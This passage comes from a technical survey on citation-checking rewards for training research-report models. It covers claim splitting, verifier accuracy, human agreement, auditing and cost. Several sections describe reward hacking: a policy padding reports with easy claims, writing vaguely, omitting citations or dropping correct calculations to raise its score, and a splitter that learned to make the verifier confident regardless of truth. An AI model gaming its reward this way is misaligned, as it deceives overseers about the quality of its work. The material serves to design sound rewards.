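Inheritance also leaves open which claims need a citation. The report in the solar example also says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Han and colleagues find no source for this, so they label it type F and do not send it to the verifier. A reward that scored only types A to C would thus ignore an invented claim as long as the policy left it uncited. Wan and colleagues prevent this by multiplying their citation score by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have at least one citation. A report with perfect citations for only half of its checkable sentences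 gets 0.5. Such a rule needs to exempt common knowledge, or the policy will learn to cite sources for facts like the capital of France.

### Claims that no single page contains

A report may claim that one plant has more staff than another, citing one page for each plant. The verifier has to read both pages together because neither supports the comparison alone. The verification prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, allows this but forbids the verifier to supply a missing premise. It also requires the verifier to preserve dates, scale and denominators. The comparison would not hold if one page counted full-time staff in 2019 and the other counted everyone in 2024. If the splitter turns the comparison into two headcounts, both can pass without the verifier checking which plant has more staff. The splitter should keep the comparison as a separate claim with both citations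 attached.

Calculations have a similar problem. If a page gives 350 staff one year and 400 the next, a writer can correctly report that employment rose by 14 per cent, but that figure isn't on the page. The splitter can send the two headcounts to the verifier and the formula to ordinary software, which computes 50 / 350 = 14.3 per cent and accepts the rounding. *CompareDR* cautions that a formula or table from a PDF cannot establish exact arithmetic by itself if it is still marked "unverified".

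The writer's own inferences are harder to handle. Wan and colleagues remove them before scoring, including conclusions that begin with "Therefore". Han and colleagues sometimes keep them. A later sentence in the solar example predicts that greater efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need, and it inherits the citation for the laboratory efficiencies. Unless that source also discusses land, a strict verifier will reject this sensible inference, which in training would push the policy to stop drawing conclusions. But if all inferences are excluded, the policy could put "this suggests that" in front of a factual claim to avoid the check. A reasonable compromise is to verify the premises and leave the conclusion to the judge that applies the rubric.

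The splitter should keep the hedges in a report's sentences. If it turns "the drug may reduce the risk" into "the drug reduces the risk", a source with tentative results won't support the claim, and the policy loses reward for being careful. Checking whether each claim follows from its original sentence, as Metropolitansky and Larson did for all four splitters, should catch this error, since "may reduce" does not imply "reduces".

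### How accurate splitters are

To test splitters, Wan and colleagues collected human-written atomic facts for 635 sentences. The best method used Gemini 3 Pro, worked on one sentence at a time and restored the context in a separate step before splitting. It reached an F1 of 81.8. F1 fell to 79.8 without the context step and to 78.8 when a single prompt did both steps. Splitting the whole answer at once gave an F1 of 80.1.

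This F1 measures ROUGE-1, the overlap in words between each machine-written fact and its closest human-written one, so it does not mean that about 82 per cent of the claims were right. "The plant employs 400 people" and "The plant employs 450 people" share four of their five words, so a claim with the wrong number scores 0.8. A good paraphrase can also score badly.

The reference lists are incomplete. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool that links claims in answers about scientific papers to their evidence, notes that no dataset contains every atomic claim in a text. A splitter therefore loses precision when it finds a valid claim that the list omits. Han and colleagues report recall instead, and their splitters found 90.7 to 96.3 per cent of the annotators' claims. The cheapest set-up, which they adopted, produced 5.19 claims per paragraph, compared with the annotators' 7.22, so it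 probably put more facts into each claim.

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) scores claims without reference lists by testing how they relate to the original text and to each other. Completeness is the probability that the claims together imply the original. Correctness is the share of claims that the original implies. Semantic entropy is computed by grouping claims that imply one another, and it rises with the number of groups. Entropy is misleading on its own. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest entropy, 2.62, but only 24 per cent completeness and 11 per cent correctness, because it produced many claims that had little to do with the text.

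Huang also trained a small splitter, DecModel, first by imitation learning and then with the three measures as a reward. The second stage raised entropy from 0.253 to 0.282 and barely changed the other two measures.

Splitting errors matter for a reward mainly by how much they change the final score. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long veterinary answers with citations, measures this effect. A manual check of 120 passages found problems in 11, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting these and rerunning the verifier changed the score by an average of 0.07 in the affected passages, but only 0.006 across all 120.

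### How fine the split should be

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible and to keep the original meaning. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could be split again into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), different splitting methods in earlier research produced from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography.

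The best claim size also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged human-written atomic facts into larger claims and recorded each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, while a small T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

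They then trained a small network to decide whether to keep splitting each claim, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. For claims of two or four facts, the verifier's confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with four fixed prompts. Accuracy was 0.12 higher on claims written by Perplexity's system, but not on claims written by ChatGPT. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked with retrieval, accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 for the fixed prompts. The network had learned to produce claims that made the verifier confident, whether or not the verifier was right.

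Other work finds little benefit from splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small verifiers, found that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised verifiers. It also took two to four times as much computation. Huang reused those figures and added results for DecModel's splits. The table shows balanced accuracy on a large collection of fact-checking datasets.

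| Verifier | Claims left whole | Split by GPT-4 | Split by DecModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.6% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Every verifier did worse with DecModel's splits than with whole claims, partly because the scoring rule passes a claim only if all its pieces pass. If a verifier correctly accepts 95 per cent of supported pieces and its errors are independent, it will accept a supported claim with four pieces 0.95⁴ = 81 per cent of the time. A reward that averages the pieces would lose only 5 per cent on average, so these results make splitting look worse than it would be in training.

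The evidence for each claim matters as well. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each smaller claim and marked the news passages relevant to it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true.

| What the model received with the rumour | F1 |
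|---|---|
| All the evidence, without a split | 0.564 |
| Small claims with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Small claims with human labels, each with its own passages | 0.627 |
| Small claims without labels, each with its own passages | 0.549 |
| Small claims with labels from Qwen3-14B, each with its own passages | 0.596 |
| Small claims with labels from Qwen3-14B, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

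The clear gain came from combining human labels with matched passages, but no training run has human labels for its claims. With the model's own labels, matching still helped a great deal. On a second dataset, which had neither labels nor matched passages, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. These experiments test whether the pieces help a model judge the whole, whereas a reward can score each piece directly. Even so, it seems wiser to give the verifier the passage relevant to each claim than to repeat an entire page.

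### When the split feeds a reward

An evaluation averages over many reports, so small splitting errors tend to cancel out. GRPO compares only a handful, so random differences in splitting can change their ranking. Suppose the splitter finds 30 claims in a report and 24 pass, for a score of 0.80. If a second run splits one of the unsupported claims into three unsupported ones, the score falls to 24 of 32, or 0.75. Another report with a score of 0.78 would rank below this one after the first run and above it after the second.

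Developers can test a splitter as *Thomson* tests judges, by scoring the same text several times. They can also reduce the noise by averaging the claim scores within each sentence, then averaging across sentences. An unsupported sentence then counts as one zero, however many claims it yields. Removing any claim that another claim from the same sentence implies would bring the score for the finer split of the Leeds sentence back from 3 of 4 to 1 of 2.

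The policy writes the text that the splitter receives and, unlike the writer in an ordinary evaluation, is trained on the resulting score. Over thousands of attempts, it can learn which kinds of sentence score higher. It can add easy claims to dilute unsupported ones. If the splitter discards ambiguous sentences, the policy can avoid the check by writing vaguely, and if the splitter ignores claims without sources, the policy can avoid it by leaving out citations. Counting a factual sentence as unsupported when the splitter cannot resolve it would remove the benefit of vagueness, but would penalize some sentences unfairly.

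Developers can watch for such changes by recording the number of claims per thousand words and the share of sentences that the splitter discards. If either rises steadily during training, they should read some of the reports before trusting a higher score.

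## Choosing a verifier and measuring its mistakes

The verifier can be an entailment model, a general language model with written instructions, or a model trained specifically to check claims. All three make mistakes, and some kinds of mistake do much more damage in training than others.

### Entailment models

A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For a reward, developers usually count entailment as support and the other two outcomes as lack of support. AutoAIS (2022) applied such a model to answers with citations. It is named after "attributable to identified sources", a standard that human raters had previously applied.

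Entailment models take little compute to run, and developers can make them stricter or more lenient by changing the probability threshold. But developers trained the early ones mostly on short texts, and a cited web page may run to thousands of words. The MiniCheck models mentioned above learned from claims paired with longer documents.

AttributionBench (2024) pooled several existing datasets of claims and cited evidence. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on this data reached a macro F1 of only about 80 (the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones). In most of the errors the researchers examined, either the model missed a fine detail or the human annotators had seen information that the model had not. This mismatch in information makes a verifier look worse than it is, so people who label test claims should read exactly the text that the verifier reads.

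Some apparent verifier errors are faults in the test. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used language models to flag doubtful labels in existing benchmarks, then read the flagged cases themselves. They classed 159 cases as ambiguous and only 68 as verifier errors. They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases to create a cleaner test, ClearFacts. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists published macro F1 scores on ClearFacts: 81.2 for MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model, about 84 for ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter verifier, and 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, without extra training.

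### General models prompted as judges

A general language model can act as a verifier if its prompt contains the claim, the source text and a definition of support. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tell the verifier to compare the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The verifier returns 1 if the page supports the claim and 0 if it contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it unverifiable, and gives a short reason.

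The researchers tested eight judges on one long report covering 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes. Software extracted 624 pairs of a claim and a citation. They had altered about 60 per cent of the claims in 19 ways, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. Six models labelled every pair, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the models' disagreements. By these labels, only 18.4 per cent of the claims had support.

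Leung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On factual support, the eight judges had kappas between 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but the uncertainty ranges for F1 overlapped for all eight. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

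Judges with similar scores can make very different mistakes. In the table, the share of unsupported claims that each judge accepted is calculated from the published F1 scores, false-fail rates and share of supported claims.

| Judge | F1 | Kappa | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | 47% | about 2% |

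These judges have similar F1 and kappa scores, but they aren't interchangeable. In a real report, where most claims are supported, GPT-OSS-120B would reject nearly half of the supported ones. The rates come from a single report full of planted errors, so they may not hold for reports that a policy writes.

### Verifiers trained for the task

*Veri-R1*, by He, Qian and colleagues (2025), trains a verifier that finds its own evidence. It takes only a claim, makes a plan and searches a fixed collection of texts up to three times. It then outputs one of three labels (support, refute or not enough information) and the IDs of the passages behind it. He and colleagues trained it with GRPO on this reward:

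R = label score × validity + evidence score + format score

The label score is 2 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence score is the number of passages in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number in either. The format score is 1 for correctly formatted output. Validity reduces the reward for lucky guesses. For a support or refute label, it is 1 if the model found every reference passage, 0.5 if it found more than half of them, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough information", it is always 1.

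Suppose the reference list has three passages, and the model gives the right label but cites two of them plus an irrelevant one. Validity is 0.5, so the label score is 1. The evidence score is 2/4 and the format score is 1, so the total is 2.5 out of 4. When He and colleagues removed the validity term from one model's training, the share of answers that covered all the evidence fell sharply after about sixty steps.

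Training raised the label accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five test sets, including from 49.6 to 61.2 per cent on FEVEROUS, which mixes text and tables, and from 54.4 to 63.4 per cent on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. GPT-4o reached 65.0 and 75.0 per cent on the same two sets without extra training. He and colleagues had kept only the roughly 70 per cent of examples that GPT-4o got right when given the evidence, so the real task is probably harder. These accuracies are too low for a reward. Veri-R1 also differs from a citation check, because it may find support on a page that the report never cited.

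SEVA, from Yuan and colleagues, fits a citation check better because it takes a claim and its source document. It outputs a list matching parts of the claim to parts of the source, a chain of reasoning, a yes-or-no label and a confidence. If the label is no, it adds an error type and a suggested fix. In their example, the claim is that 60 per cent of participants "significantly improved", but the source says only that 60 per cent showed improvement. SEVA matches the percentage, finds no match for "significantly", labels the claim unsupported and suggests deleting the word.

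A 3-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate about 5,000 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, then was trained with GRPO. Rewarding only the correct label produced no progress in 350 steps. When most of the reward went to the other parts of the output instead, macro F1 on ClearFacts rose from 64.9 to 69.0, compared with 69.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The share of answers that software could parse rose from 72 to 100 per cent, which is useful in a reward because a claim goes unscored if its verdict can't be read.

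SEVA's reported evidence-matching score also rose, from 0.917 to 0.997, but its formula mainly checks that the quoted passages exist, have a sensible length and carry a valid status. It doesn't test whether the match is correct. The reward also made the model too strict, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the extra credit a correct rejection could earn for an error type and a fix. They report a false alarm rate of 35.9 per cent on ClearFacts.

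A general model with a tested prompt is the easiest verifier to start with. A small trained verifier makes sense once developers have enough labelled claims from their own reports. Its main advantage is lower cost, which the next section covers.

### How often verifiers and people agree

Most researchers test a judge by having people label a sample of the same claims. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to little better than chance, and much of the variation comes from the labels, the sampling and what the annotators saw.

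*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, examined whether verbatim quotes support the claims attached to them. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), on citation failures in search assistants, three annotators labelled 200 samples for each of five classification tasks. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used samples split equally between claims that one of the judges had accepted and claims it had rejected. *GANDR* (2026) tested a legal citation checker with four possible verdicts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested the judge that scores citations in AstaBench's report-writing test by giving annotators the same claims it had assessed.

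| Source | People with one another | Verifier with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | κ 0.853 | κ 0.858 and 0.810 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Krippendorff's α at least 0.811 | κ 0.788 to 0.879 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 87.8% | 90.2% and 95.0% for Gemini 3 Flash |
| *GANDR* | κ 0.846 (88.5%) | κ 0.275 (45.8%) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Not measured for citations | 69% on claims, 75% on citations |

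Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance but can handle more than two annotators.

The figure for *GANDR* is low partly because it uses four labels. The tool and the lawyers often agreed that a claim lacked full support but chose different labels for the problem. The least reliable label was "miscited", which the lawyers had chosen for only 15 of the 35 claims the tool gave it to. A reward that needs only "supported" or "unsupported" avoids many of these disagreements.

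Judges also differed in whether they were too strict or too lenient. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators checked 70 pairs, and both agreed with all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts. When they disagreed with the judge, the judge had almost always been stricter. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested was usually more lenient than the experts, so the claims it accepted deserved less trust. In the multimodal study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers attributed this to the model applying the rule against overstated claims more strictly.

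Agreement rates can overstate a verifier's accuracy when annotators see its verdicts first, because they may be inclined to accept them. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks articles generated by a language model, showed annotators the judge's verdict and asked whether they agreed. They agreed with 87.9 to 93.9 per cent of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. The paper reports that individual errors largely cancel out in the total, but the human labels changed the number of supported claims by 4 out of 33 in one sample. GRPO often relies on score differences between reports that are smaller than that.

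Human judges make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Some human judges hadn't read the passages carefully and marked supported sentences as having no support. When a second person and another model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge.

### DeepFact and the limits of expert labels

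In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably experts check research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote six questions in their own specialty, and research agents from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project answered them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and labelled important or risky sentences from each.

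The researchers hid claims with known answers among the sentences. Some were sentences from the reports, altered to contain an error such as a false citation, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. Others were narrow claims that their cited source clearly supported. The students knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay, yet they labelled only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

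Of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set, 120 contained an inserted error. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent, so the experts must have accepted many false claims. Their score therefore mainly measures how often they missed inserted errors. It is a poor guide to how they would do on an ordinary mix of true and false claims, and probably understates their ability.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts revise their labels in a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

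1. A verification agent checks each claim without copying the current label.
2. If it disagrees with the label, it submits its own verdict, with evidence and reasons.
3. An expert compares the agent's case with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers save the revised labels as a new version of the benchmark and score the agent against it.

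They ran three such rounds with progressively stronger agents. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 80.4, then 85.3 and finally 90.9 per cent. In 22.4 per cent of the hidden-claim decisions, an expert who had been wrong adopted the agent's correct verdict. In 13.3 per cent, an expert who had been right kept their label when the agent was wrong, and in 2.8 per cent the agent led an expert to abandon a correct label.

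The experts saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked them without help, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. The three later audits together took less time than the first round, which used 65.5 per cent of the experts' hours. In a simulation where experts reviewed only three-quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

The resulting benchmark has 944 sentences from 20 reports. A sentence counts as supported only if sources back every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. If any part is contradicted, the sentence is labeled contradictory. If nothing is contradicted but any part lacks evidence, it is labeled inconclusive. For scoring, Huang and colleagues merge the last two labels into "unsupported".

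They also built a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches the web for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because summaries often omit the fact that decides the verdict. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. The table compares it with other verifiers on the 621 test sentences. The final column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

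| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 23% |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 44% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 20% |

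VeriScore and SAFE read search snippets and reject a claim when the snippets don't contain it. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, reads far more but accepts almost any claim on the right topic, including roughly four out of five unsupported ones. It would therefore be nearly useless as a reward, despite its accuracy of 69.1 per cent.

DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated, because two of the three agents that proposed label changes were versions of DeepFact-Eval. Experts had to approve each change, but some labels may still reflect its reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits can tune a benchmark to the agents involved. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets, and raised its estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6 to 94.7 per cent after reviewing the cases where it disagreed with the labels. This review could only raise the estimate, because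 it left out cases where the verifier and the label agreed but were both wrong.

DeepFact-Eval's main drawback as a report-writing reward is that it checks claims against the open web, so it measures factuality rather than faithfulness to the fetched sources. Huang and colleagues consider this a strength because it covers uncited claims and catches outdated sources. Developers who want to reward faithfulness can still use the audit procedure to label their own claims against saved pages.

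### Where verifiers go wrong

Verifiers most often miss small changes to a true claim. The judges tested by Leung and colleagues rejected almost all claims that said the opposite of the truth, but only about 86 per cent of those that understated a number or an effect, credited the wrong person or mixed true and false details. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that an early version of SEVA was right on 42 per cent of cases with a swapped name but 78 per cent of those with an invented detail.

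People disagree with each other about partial support, and so do models. In the TREC 2024 study, people and language models disagreed mostly about passages that supported part of a sentence. Splitting sentences into atomic claims removes some of these cases. It doesn't help when a page says that a drug "may" work and the claim says that it does, so the verifier's instructions need a rule for such cases. Leung and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the cases on which their labelling models disagreed included at least one half-mark, even though the instructions allowed only 0 or 1.

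Inference is harder to define. Most people would accept that a company with plants in Leeds and Lyon operates in two countries, but fewer would accept that a drug is safe because one trial found no serious side effects. Huang and colleagues give an example from SciFact, which labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but a rare mutation appeared in 0.7 per cent of patients and 0.4 per cent of other women, so the claim is broader than the finding. Training or tuning a verifier on such labels would teach it to accept overgeneralisation.

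Verifiers also rely on knowledge from their training. According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini does this when a claim sounds right, even if the document doesn't contain it. On a test built around common misconceptions, it scored a macro F1 of 48.6, compared with 82.7 for SEVA, whose training rewards it for citing the source at every step. A verifier with this weakness would reward a report writer for facts that the writer remembered and attached to an unrelated page.

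Verifiers make more mistakes on long evidence because the support for a claim may be spread over several parts of a document. The results for VeriScore and SAFE suggest that verifiers that read only snippets reject many supported claims for this reason. A verifier that reads the entire page avoids the problem but uses more compute.

### What wrong verdicts do to the reward

Let s be the true share of a report's claims that have support. The true-pass rate is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. On average, the report's score is:

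observed support = s × (true-pass rate) + (1 − s) × (false-pass rate)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, which is close to DeepFact-Eval's performance. If a policy raises its share of supported claims, s, from 0.80 to 0.90, the observed score rises from 0.76 to 0.83.

| True support | Observed support | Share of claims rejected | Rejected claims that in fact have support |
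|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 70% |

The true improvement of 0.10 shows up as only 0.07 because the score moves in proportion to the gap between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. At s = 0.95, the verifier wrongly rejects 0.095 of all claims and correctly rejects 0.04, so about 70 per cent of its rejections are wrong. A verifier that works well on a weak policy may reject mostly supported claims once the policy has improved.

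If the two error rates are the same for every kind of claim, GRPO's normalisation would cancel the shrinkage when the claim score is the only reward. When developers add the claim score to a rubric score, however, the shrinkage reduces the claim score's influence on the total. With the 0.15 weight that *Dr.Credit* gives to citations, a true lead of 0.4 in claim score would add about 0.04 to the total instead of 0.06.

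In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the false-pass and false-fail rates separately and adjust the training for them, which improved models on reasoning tasks. They also estimate the false-fail rate during training by allowing appeals of rejected answers. In a claim check, appeals can also pass more unsupported claims. Suppose a verifier with a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2 rechecked every claim it rejected. If its errors were independent, the true-pass rate would rise to 0.99, but the false-pass rate would rise to 0.36, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.70 to 0.63. An appeal therefore needs a better verifier or better evidence than the first check had.

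### Why systematic errors are worse

Random verifier errors mainly slow training down. Suppose two reports have 30 claims each, with 80 per cent of the claims supported in one and 90 per cent in the other. If the verifier accepts 90 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent, the better report scores higher roughly 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of comparisons push the policy in the wrong direction, but the errors fall on different kinds of claims each time, so they largely cancel out over thousands of groups.

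Systematic errors don't cancel, because they depend on something the policy can change. Suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of ordinary supported claims but only 30 per cent of correct calculations. A report with 27 supported ordinary claims and three correct calculations would score 0.84 on average, and the same report without the calculations would score 0.90. Under the constant rates above, true support would have to rise by almost 0.09 to produce the same gain, yet leaving out the calculations makes the report no more faithful. Leaving them out raises the score in every group that contains such reports, so the policy learns to do it.

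In a related prediction, Leung and colleagues warn that strict judges may teach models to hedge too much or cite too little, though they trained no model to test this. Strictness wouldn't have that effect if it applied equally to all claims, but it rarely does. A judge that is strict mostly about bold claims will teach hedging. If a judge is lenient, policies can learn to make the kinds of false claim it accepts.

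The average error rate doesn't show which kinds of claims a verifier gets wrong. A verifier with 85 per cent accuracy and scattered errors may be a better basis for training than one with 90 per cent accuracy whose errors all involve numbers.

### Auditing the verifier before a run

Published accuracy figures can't replace a test on the reports that the verifier will actually score. Developers can run one before training starts:

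1. Generate reports on training prompts with the policy that will begin the run, and save the tool logs. Apply the splitter, the page limits and the verifier exactly as in training.
2. Sample accepted and rejected claims separately, and include enough numbers, comparisons, inferences and claims about long pages to measure each kind. Limit the number of claims from any one report.
3. Add hidden claims with known answers. Changing one detail in a supported claim is quick and makes an unsupported one.
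4. Have two people label every claim from the same text that the verifier read, without seeing its verdict. They should also note factual statements that the splitter missed, since labelling only its output can't reveal those.
5. Show them the verifier's verdict and reasons wherever the labels disagree, and let them revise their own labels, as in Audit-then-Score. Keep the original labels too, so that it is clear how much the verifier influenced the final ones.
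6. Calculate the true-pass and false-pass rates, overall and for each kind of claim, and correct for the sampling.
7. Score the same reports several times to measure random variation. For some prompts, check that the verifier ranks the policy's reports in the same order as the human labels do.

The correction in step 6 can change the result a lot. Suppose the verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 claims and rejects 200, and people label 100 from each group. They find that 6 of the 100 accepted claims are unsupported and that 40 of the 100 rejected claims are supported.

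| | Rates from the sample alone | Rates after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| True-pass rate | 94 / 134 = 0.70 | 752 / 832 = 0.90 |
| False-pass rate | 6 / 66 = 0.09 | 48 / 168 = 0.29 |

The sample contains as many rejected claims as accepted ones, which makes the verifier look much stricter than it is. To correct for this, each accepted claim in the sample counts as eight claims and each rejected one as two. The false-pass rate is still uncertain, because with 6 errors in 100 accepted claims, the true error rate among accepted claims could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 per cent. That would put the false-pass rate between roughly 0.12 and 0.46. If false passes are the main worry, labelling more accepted claims is better than splitting the effort evenly.

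Developers should decide before looking at the results what would stop the run, such as a much lower true-pass rate for one kind of claim than for the rest. A clearer instruction or a better passage will often fix such a gap, but a larger model may not. The hidden claims can stay in use during training, but developers need to repeat the rest of the audit on new reports from time to time, because the policy's writing changes and the error rates can change with it.

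## Checking full web pages at a cost that training can bear

Suppose a report has 36 citations, about DR Tulu's average on one benchmark, and each cited page is 8,000 tokens long. A verifier that reads the whole page for every citation reads 36 × 8,000 = 288,000 tokens per report. GRPO needs a score for every report in a group, so a group of eight requires 2.3 million tokens. If software picks out the four most relevant 256-token passages for each claim instead, the verifier reads about 37,000 tokens per report and 295,000 per group.

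*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, estimates the cost of fact-checking from the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table below applies the input price to 10,000 reports and also shows a hypothetical model at a tenth of that price. This is a modest run, since QUEST's reinforcement learning used 1,133 tasks, and eight attempts at each would make about 9,000 answers in a single pass. The table assumes that the 36 citations point to 12 different pages and that the report itself is 3,000 tokens long.

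| What the verifier reads | Input tokens per report | 10,000 reports at $3 per million | 10,000 reports at $0.30 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole page for each citation | 288,000 | $8,640 | $864 |
| Each page once, with all the claims that cite it | 96,000 | $2,880 | $288 |
| Four 256-token passages per claim | 36,864 | $1,106 | $111 |
| Four passages each for 12 randomly chosen claims | 12,288 | $369 | $37 |
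| The report once, with eight 512-token passages | 7,096 | $213 | $21 |

These figures leave out the verifier's instructions and output, which make up a larger share of the cost as the input shrinks. A 100-token explanation for each verdict costs 5.4 cents per report at the Sonnet price, which adds 6 per cent to the cost of reading whole pages but 49 per cent to the cost of reading passages. A verifier that returns only a label avoids most of this extra cost, but developers then lose the explanations, which help them audit its mistakes.

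The tool log saves a large expense because the verifier doesn't need to search the web. *VEX-Bench* prices each search at 2.5 cents, and searches made up about two-thirds of the cost of fact-checking an article. One search for each of 36 claims would cost 90 cents per report, slightly more than reading all 36 pages in full at the Sonnet price. Verifiers that do their own research cost far more. Huang and colleagues, who tested verifiers for research reports, estimated that GPT-Researcher cost $0.18 per claim, or about $6.50 for 36 claims. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

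### Sending passages instead of pages

The setting of four 256-token passages comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which used VeriScore as a baseline training reward. The paper's software cuts saved web pages into chunks of that length, ranks them for each claim with BM25, and sends the top four to the verifier, Qwen3-32B. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim and gives rare words more weight.

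In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) check what peer reviewers say about machine-learning papers against the papers themselves, using either the full paper or retrieved passages. Reading the full paper took about 21,000 tokens per claim, compared with about 2,200 for retrieved passages. As a simple test, they gave the verifier 500 claims from the papers, all of which it should accept. The table gives the results for one verifier, o4-mini. A dense retriever represents the meanings of the claim and each passage as lists of numbers and compares them. A reranker is a second model that reads the claim together with each candidate passage and reorders the list.

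| What o4-mini read | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Passages found with BM25 | 81.8% |
| Passages found with BM25, then reranked | 87.0% |
| Passages found with a dense retriever | 85.2% |
| Passages found with a dense retriever, then reranked | 90.4% |
| The full paper | 86.6% |

With the best retriever, a tenth of the text gave a slightly better result than the full paper. The full-paper test left out papers too long for the model, so the two sets of claims may differ a little. Since every claim is true, the test does not measure false passes, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100 per cent.

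Results were much worse on the reviewers' own claims. Two other models and a human had labelled these claims from the paper's text, choosing from four labels that included "partially supported" and "not determined". The accuracy of o4-mini against those labels was between 49 and 51 per cent with all four retrieval methods. Because the choice of retriever made almost no difference, the difficulty probably lay in interpreting the claims. Better retrieval is worth using when the claims are plain statements of fact, as many claims in a research report are.

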